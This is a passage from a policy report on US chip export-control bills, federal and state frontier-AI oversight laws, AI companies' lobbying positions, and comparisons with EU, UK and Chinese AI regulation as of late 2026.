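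The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts introduced it with Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim and Republican Jim Risch. It would require American officials to persuade allied countries to stop their equipment makers from supplying chip manufacturers in adversarial nations. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, according to Faisal. If they missed that deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The AI Action Plan already included this threat, but without a deadline.

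The companies most affected are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The bill covers maintenance as well as sales because chipmaking machines need regular servicing and spare parts, and a Chinese factory may own many that it bought legally. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China, but negotiators agreed to require American permission instead. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government has objected on its behalf.

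### The defence bill and the Nvidia hearing

Supporters chose the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 they began moving the three measures into the Senate version. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The chip bills had support from both parties, but the Senate bill was stuck until after the November elections.

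By then the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the subject much more prominent. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that tighter controls might attract a veto-proof majority of two thirds in both chambers. Republican Senator Kevin Cramer predicted that members of the Banking Committee would "put the screws to these people" even if Trump pressed his party to drop the issue.

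On 3 December, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, approved including the three bills in the defence bill. According to Faisal, this was the last approval leaders needed, and they expected to release the defence bill within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it. The GAIN AI Act failed during the same final negotiations a year earlier, so an agreement among leaders is strong evidence of support but does not guarantee passage. If the bills do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they expire and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

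Scott opened a three-hour hearing with Huang shortly after giving his approval. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott naming smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. If advanced chips were reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut". Banks confronted Huang over Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills.

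Warren's opening statement shows why chip controls attract broader support than domestic regulation. She said she wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and would fight for that in the next Congress. But she added that, "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. A senator can therefore vote for the chip bills without taking a position on how American companies should develop AI.

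The committee also wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the administration. He is due to appear on 17 December, and Mollman and Feldman report that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not. Trump has been more supportive of Huang and called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) quotes a post Trump wrote during the hearing, in which he asked for a "strong, tough, and concise" investigation and said Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important.

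### Bills to oversee American developers

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than the 2023 reporting requirement. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information about their models on request. They could not release a covered model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which does not appear to have voted on it.

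On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formal introduction. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

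The plan would cover the security of model weights, the company's response to serious incidents, and the risks of using models internally, including a model evading oversight. The draft would have covered more dangers than the voluntary review. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that large developers would face audits twice a year.

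On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that it kept the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports. The bill's duties depend on the developer's size and also include risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan was one of the bill's five original cosponsors.

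The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, came in September from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban may be easier to pass, but it would still restrict research that leading American companies already do.

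### State laws with federal thresholds

California and New York have meanwhile enacted laws that impose duties on frontier developers and use the compute threshold from the repealed federal order. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. BIS's 2024 proposal had left open whether to count fine-tuning.

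Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when releasing it. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

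New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. But New York allows only 72 hours for incident reports and assigns oversight to an office in its financial regulator.

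These laws replace only part of what the federal government lost in January 2025. Neither requires developers to announce training runs in advance or report large computing clusters. But large developers must regularly send a California state emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, which can include unreleased models. The Commerce Department can now get this information only if developers volunteer it.

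### The fight over state laws

A federal law can override, or preempt, state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate tied a revised version to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was probably weaker than the vote suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter, voted to strike it.

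In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported that Republican leaders tried again that autumn to ban state AI laws. They hoped to use the annual defence bill but could not get enough support. The final bill of December 2025 contained neither the ban nor the GAIN AI Act.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that conflicted with federal policy. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also instructed advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave states free to legislate on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure and their own use of AI.

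An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration must win in court, find an existing federal statute that overrides the state law, or persuade Congress to pass one. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these efforts since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can cancel state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Agencies can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given them the power.

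As a compromise, the Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave laws on their use in place. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace the state duties with federal ones. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

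Its supporters argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state for a model they train once and sell nationwide. This is reasonable in principle, but the burden is fairly small so far because California and New York have adopted similar rules. A stronger version of the argument is that other states may adopt different rules and federal officials have better access to intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks.

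Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little in return for overriding the states. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. For frontier safety alone, overriding the states could be worthwhile, because the draft included audits and daily fines that SB 53 lacks. But a new risk might emerge during the three years when states would be unable to act, and Congress might respond too slowly.

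### Why the chip bills moved faster

Committee jurisdiction helped the chip bills. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees oversee export controls, so supporters knew whom they had to persuade. General AI bills can involve commerce, science, the courts and employment, so more committees can claim them. The chip bills also build on a licensing system that BIS has run for years, while the oversight bills would have to create a new one. But one chamber can still stall a chip bill. The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, and the Senate had still not voted on it two years later.

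The defence bill solved part of that problem, because members rarely want to vote against military funding over a single provision. But adding a measure to a defence bill is not always enough, since attempts to pass the GAIN AI Act and the ban on state laws that way had both failed in 2025.

Industry opposition is an even weaker explanation. Technology companies fought the chip bills too, and Nvidia helped defeat one of them. During 2026, smuggling and the allegations against Nvidia made the company's position much harder to defend. But support for the chip bills had been growing before the scandal, as the 42 to 0 vote in March and the July agreement in the Senate show.

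Agreement about China probably mattered most. Republicans who oppose most AI regulation could support the chip bills as defence measures, and Democrats who want more regulation had no reason to object. The oversight bills have no such shared purpose. Their sponsors disagree about whether the government should require published plans, test models before release or stop the most advanced research. Many Republicans also want any federal standard to replace state laws that many Democrats want to keep.

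Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump could veto either, and Democrats are divided over preemption, as the criticism of Trahan showed.

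## What AI developers and chipmakers asked for

Critics often accuse frontier AI developers of supporting chip controls on China while opposing rules on their own use of computing power. This closely describes OpenAI's 2025 proposals but only partly describes the positions of Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Anthropic supported both kinds of rule, and Nvidia opposed both for most of the period.

Several companies set out their positions in early 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The table combines those submissions with other filings and public statements:

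| Company | Chip exports | Federal reporting or licensing | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep and tighten the Diffusion rule (April 2025) | Required testing if evidence shows critical risks (March 2025) | Endorsed California's SB 53 (September 2025) |
| OpenAI | Strict limits for China, no country caps (March 2025) | Voluntary cooperation (March 2025) | Opposed SB 1047 (August 2024); asked for preemption (March 2025) |
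| Google | "Balanced" controls with less burden on cloud companies (March 2025) | National framework based on technical standards (March 2025) | Asked for preemption (March 2025) |
| Microsoft | Keep the Diffusion rule's security standards, drop its caps (February 2025) | Licences for the most capable models (May 2023) | Reportedly lobbied for a moratorium (June 2025) |
| Meta | No public position on the GAIN AI Act (November 2025) | Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he cancelled the testing order (May 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); reportedly lobbied for a moratorium (June 2025) |
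| xAI | No detailed public position | Musk spoke to Trump before he cancelled the testing order (May 2026) | Musk supported SB 1047 (August 2024) |
| Nvidia | Opposed the Diffusion rule (January 2025) and the GAIN AI Act (December 2025); said to back the pending bills (December 2026) | Signed the voluntary accord (September 2026) | Huang criticised state AI laws (December 2025) |

Less is on record about what Meta and xAI asked for than about the other companies' requests. Meyer (2025) noted that Meta, unlike its main competitors, had not publicised its proposals for the Action Plan. The moratorium entries come from a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium.

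### What they wanted for chip exports

Anthropic asked for the strictest controls. On 6 March 2025, it urged the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, which it considered a loophole because the chip is so good at generating text (Anthropic, 2025). BIS did so the following month. Anthropic also worried that smugglers would exploit the Diffusion rule's exemption for orders of up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. Ten front companies that each placed one such order would get 17,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than six months.

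Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, gives its reasons at greater length. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows 2.8-fold in two years. Anthropic took this as a sign that export controls were working. However, the first broad chip controls came about a year after the Chinese slowdown began, which weakens that inference. Epoch AI also described one of its underlying estimates as speculative.

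Anthropic also argued that a fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve. It cited a forecast that by 2027 countries restricted to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. This would happen only if the government left the limit unchanged, and in January 2026 BIS raised it enough to let China apply for the H200.

OpenAI also wanted strict controls on China, but fewer limits on other countries. In its submission of 13 March 2025, by global affairs head Lehane (2025), it proposed keeping the Diffusion rule's three tiers but moving most countries into the top one. The middle tier would have contained only countries with a history of letting chips leak to China. OpenAI suggested extending the controls on China to chips for large-scale inference, which would have covered the H20. It was more hesitant about restricting its own product, and wrote that controls on model weights,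 "if any", should not hold back the spread of American models. Anthropic had recommended such controls.

The cloud companies objected mainly to the parts of the Diffusion rule that limited their own growth. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, supported the rule's security standards and its restrictions on how customers could use the chips. It opposed the caps on countries such as Poland, where Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion. Microsoft argued that customers there would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not be sure of getting American computing power later.

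Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers but supported more resources for BIS. Oracle's Glueck (2025) attacked the rule in *America Last* while insisting that there was "no daylight" between the technology industry and China hawks.

Nvidia had the most to lose from chip controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned more abroad than in the United States and that 17 per cent of its revenue came from China. Its vice president Ned Finkle called the Diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided" in a statement reprinted by TechPowerUp (2025). Anthropic had written that smugglers hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". Nvidia added that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory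 in AI", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. Huang later admitted that smuggling takes place, but his admission does not confirm that smugglers used these methods.

### What they wanted at home

OpenAI and Microsoft once asked for much stricter domestic rules than the government ever imposed. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The same month, Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them, and supported know-your-customer checks by cloud providers.

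Neither company got a licensing system, and OpenAI changed its position. In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for protection from liability, including from state laws on frontier model security. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override those laws. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

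This proposal would have given companies something valuable in exchange for cooperation that they could end at any time. The government would have gained access to some models but no power to demand information about a dangerous one.

Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It argued that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It preferred technical standards to legal thresholds because standards can keep pace with the technology. That last point is a fair criticism of the 10^26 threshold, but a standard requires no one to report anything unless a law or contract refers to it.

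Even Anthropic asked for little binding federal regulation in March 2025. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical national-security risks, but that the government first needed the capacity to judge that evidence. It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and to reward better security through government contracts rather than make security standards compulsory. Trump had revoked the reporting requirement six weeks earlier, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked him to restore it.

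By July, after the Action Plan's release, Anthropic was calling for both strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development. In June 2026 it also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair legal process.

The companies differed most clearly over state laws. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Seven months later, OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal arrangement. Google and Meta also objected to the bill, while Elon Musk of xAI called supporting it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it.

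In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove penalties from SB 1047 that could apply before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned state oversight body. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later. OpenAI did not oppose the bill outright, but asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both companies welcomed the amended version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amodei had publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws, calling it too blunt.

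Of the seven companies, then, only OpenAI clearly fits the accusation, and even the testing plan it supported in May 2026 was voluntary.

### Nvidia and the chip bills

Nvidia and some of its largest customers disagreed over the GAIN AI Act. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) reported in November that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the act and that Google and Meta had taken no position.

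On 3 December, Huang met separately with Trump and with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). He told reporters that American companies should get "the best and the most and first", but he opposed requiring this by law, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. Five days later Trump approved H200 sales to China, and negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act that same month.

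This sequence does not prove that Huang changed anyone's mind, since the White House had its own reasons to want chip sales. But he had access that few other executives had. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators and a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, but not for a public hearing.

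Nvidia's opposition continued into the autumn of 2026. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions in the new defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act.

By the Senate hearing of 3 December, Nvidia had told senators that it backed the pending bills. Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his GAIN AI Act, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reports that Huang did not recall the comment, which leaves some doubt about how firm Nvidia's support is.

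The new position would cost Nvidia little in the short term, because it had already stopped selling the H200 in China and was unlikely to get licences for Blackwell chips. The scandal over Huang had also made opposing the bills much riskier politically. Whether Nvidia accepts an extension when the 18-month ban expires will be a better test of its new position.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Banks's own figure of $5 million probably overstates what Nvidia spent on a single bill. In mid-November, GMT Eight's *AI War Escalates* (2025) put the company's lobbying so far that year at nearly $3.5 million. Companies report federal lobbying quarterly, so that total would cover the nine months to September. At the same pace, Nvidia would have spent about $4.7 million on all its lobbying for the full year. Banks may have been using the annual total or including spending that the disclosure rules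 do not cover, such as advertising.

Either figure is far more than the $640,000 that Nvidia reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024. But $5 million is only about 0.2 per cent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China in a single quarter of 2026. Among the developers, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though that total covers many subjects besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

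Much more money went into elections, where the main dispute was over domestic regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, during his run for Congress. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

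In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI transparency rules and chip export controls and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Leading the Future and Meta together then had more than nine times as much to spend. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so final spending was probably higher on both sides.

The election spending supports the accusation against the industry better than the companies' filings do. The largest sums went to people who wanted fewer state rules, and none of the main funds on that side made chip controls its priority. However, Brockman's donations do not represent OpenAI's official position, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, not a frontier developer.

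### Commercial interest or sincere concern

Chip controls can benefit an American AI developer by weakening its Chinese competitors, and they may also leave more chips for American buyers at lower prices. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* describes support for the GAIN AI Act in these terms, with each company seeking an advantage over its rivals. The act would also have let "trusted entities" export chips without individual licences, which investingLive (2025) notes would have made the cloud companies' foreign operations easier.

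OpenAI's submission suggested security rules for data centres in friendly countries, including a ban on Chinese models that threaten privacy or security, and it described DeepSeek's models in similar terms. DeepSeek gives its models away, so such a ban would have removed a free competitor from some of OpenAI's most valuable markets, though the security concern could still be real.

AI developers who supported chip controls may have been sincere, since people who expect AI to become extremely powerful have good reason to care who controls it. Anthropic told the government in March 2025 that such systems could arrive as early as late 2026, and that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine the whole export control system. Its representative at a Senate hearing that December, Chhabra (2025), had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, so he supported chip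 controls before he had any commercial reason to.

A developer could support controls on China out of worry or greed, so that support does not reveal its motive. Positions that hurt the developer's own business are better evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei also kept attacking chip sales to China after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In January 2026 he compared the sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. Both actions suggest that Anthropic's worry is sincere, although cutting off Chinese customers also made it harder for them to copy its models.

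Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence, because the company acknowledged that the law would mostly formalise what it and other developers already did. However, the law's heaviest duties fall on large developers such as Anthropic and do not apply to most start-ups. This counts against one version of the commercial reading, in which large companies seek regulation to keep out small ones.

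Companies' future choices could provide better evidence. If chips became plentiful, a company that only wanted more supply would lose interest in export controls. The cloud companies could show that they care about more than their own exemption by supporting a bill without the "trusted entities" clause. Developers could support compulsory outside audits, which would cost them more than publishing plans they already have. Internal documents might be the best evidence, but congressional investigators have so far concentrated on Nvidia.

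## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China compare

The European Union (EU) does nearly the reverse of the United States, placing binding duties on frontier developers but few controls of its own on what goes abroad. The United Kingdom tests models with the developers' consent and restricts a small set of chip technologies. China requires its companies' public chatbots to pass an official assessment, and it uses trade controls to pressure other countries and favour its own chipmakers.

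### The European threshold and its duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue against the classification but must still notify the Commission.

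The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16,000 H100s would reach it in about 18 days, compared with six months for the American threshold, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $14 million. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission could raise the threshold without a new law, because Article 51 lets it amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

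Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will pass it, so the Commission may receive notice before training ends. They must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these duties cover, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

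This goes further than the 2023 American reporting requirement, though neither regime makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model.

In its answers to developers, the European Commission explains that the duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A San Francisco company that plans to sell in Europe must therefore notify the Commission about a very large model, although no general federal rule requires it to notify the US government.

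Most large developers have agreed to show compliance with the EU AI Act through a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral among the signatories in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that refuse the code are still bound by the Act and must show compliance in some other way.

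### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission could not punish developers that ignored the rules during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require safety measures. The Commission says it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, far more than California's law allows.

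The EU did weaken other parts of the Act just before enforcement began, out of concern about competitiveness. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. The new date for one large group of these systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. But the amendment kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Pearce of the law firm K&L Gates, so the frontier duties were not delayed.

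The first known use of the new powers came within a month. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission announced on 1 September that it had sent questions to more than 30 companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, says that these questions were about copyright and that a separate, smaller set went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Those developers had to explain how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

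A request for information is only a preliminary step, and the AI Office may be cautious. It calls informal technical discussions its "first tool of choice". Soares reports that it has 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more people. President Trump has also threatened to retaliate against the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The largest AI developers are American too, so a heavy fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response.

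### Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, to which it added some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing components in late 2025. But national governments decide on the licences, and the Dutch government's decisions matter most for AI chips because ASML is based in the Netherlands.

ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength short enough to produce very fine features. American officials lobbied the Dutch government, which let ASML's licence to send one of these machines to China lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict more equipment. From September 2023 ASML needed Dutch licences to export the better versions of its older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips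 if a factory exposes each layer several times. The Dutch government extended the licence requirement to two older models a year later, and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

The Dutch rules name no target country, and ministers cite the Netherlands' own security to justify them. But the sequence of events suggests that American pressure determined the timing. The two machine models added in 2024 were already under American export rules, so the change partly moved the licensing decision from the American government to the Dutch government. The MATCH Act would increase the pressure on the Dutch government.

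### European access to Claude Mythos

In 2026 the EU found that a right to examine models has limited use when another government influences who receives them. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a group of mainly American companies. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that European banks, software companies and governments could not use Mythos to test their defences. Thirty members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to obtain access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

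Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to press Anthropic on access to its Mythos model. *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg report of 28 May carried in the Miami Herald, cited one unnamed person who said that any final decision "would likely require approval from the U.S. government". According to the trade news site PPC Land, CNBC reported on 1 June that people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had said it needed American permission, and that Washington opposed sharing the model widely with foreign governments.

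Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with the White House's earlier refusal to let Anthropic widen its programme. Anthropic probably needed permission for political rather than legal reasons at that stage, because Commerce is not known to have required a licence before the June directive.

By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The directive blocked that access before ENISA had begun testing. The EU had to take its case to the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission objected that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026).

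The American directive explains only part of the delay. Commerce withdrew it on 30 June, and the next day the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes much of the wait to bargaining over the kind of access, and notes that ENISA did not receive the newer version, 5.1. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

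The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents ENISA's testing as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. That seems too generous. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman said in May that the EU would use its August powers to get Mythos "if needed", but there is no public sign that it did. ENISA is not the regulator, and it joined a programme that Anthropic runs, for defensive work only. The Act covers models placed on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that a model it had offered to a few selected partners was not on that market. Even a valid European demand would not have protected the company from American criminal penalties in June.

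### Testing by consent in Britain

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. Developers take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot demand a model or block its release. But it was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, months before ENISA. Its expertise and good relations got it further than the EU got with a legal power. According to Techzine's unnamed source, however, the institute did not receive version 5.1 either.

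Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the promised bill to align with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which would delay it by at least another year. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced it.

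Britain's export controls are narrow and rarely concern finished AI chips. In April 2024 it began to require licences for certain semiconductor technologies, including designs for an advanced type of transistor and some specialised electron microscopes. Britain also reviews investments. In 2022 ministers ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell most of its stake in a chip factory in Newport, and stopped a Hong Kong company from buying a British maker of chip-design software.

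Britain has one important AI hardware company, Arm, which is based in Cambridge and designs processor cores that other companies build into their own chips. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because Arm expected the American and British governments to refuse licences.

*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption from the directive to Anthropic in June 2026, the American government answered that there was "zero chance". British officials could test American models only while both the developer and the American government were willing.

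### China's rules for public services

China regulates generative AI according to who can use it and what it produces. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators test the service themselves before it launches, so the filing works much like a licence. By the end of March 2025, they had accepted filings for 346 services.

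A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies must check for, starting with content that threatens state power or the socialist system and including discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. Each company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

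China's approval process does not depend on training compute. A small public chatbot has to go through it, while a far larger model that a company trains for its own research does not. China has also begun to address severe risks. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance and does not require developers to report training runs. Chinese developers therefore face stricter approval requirements than American ones before releasing a model to the public, but the checks would do little to find a model that could help design a pathogen.

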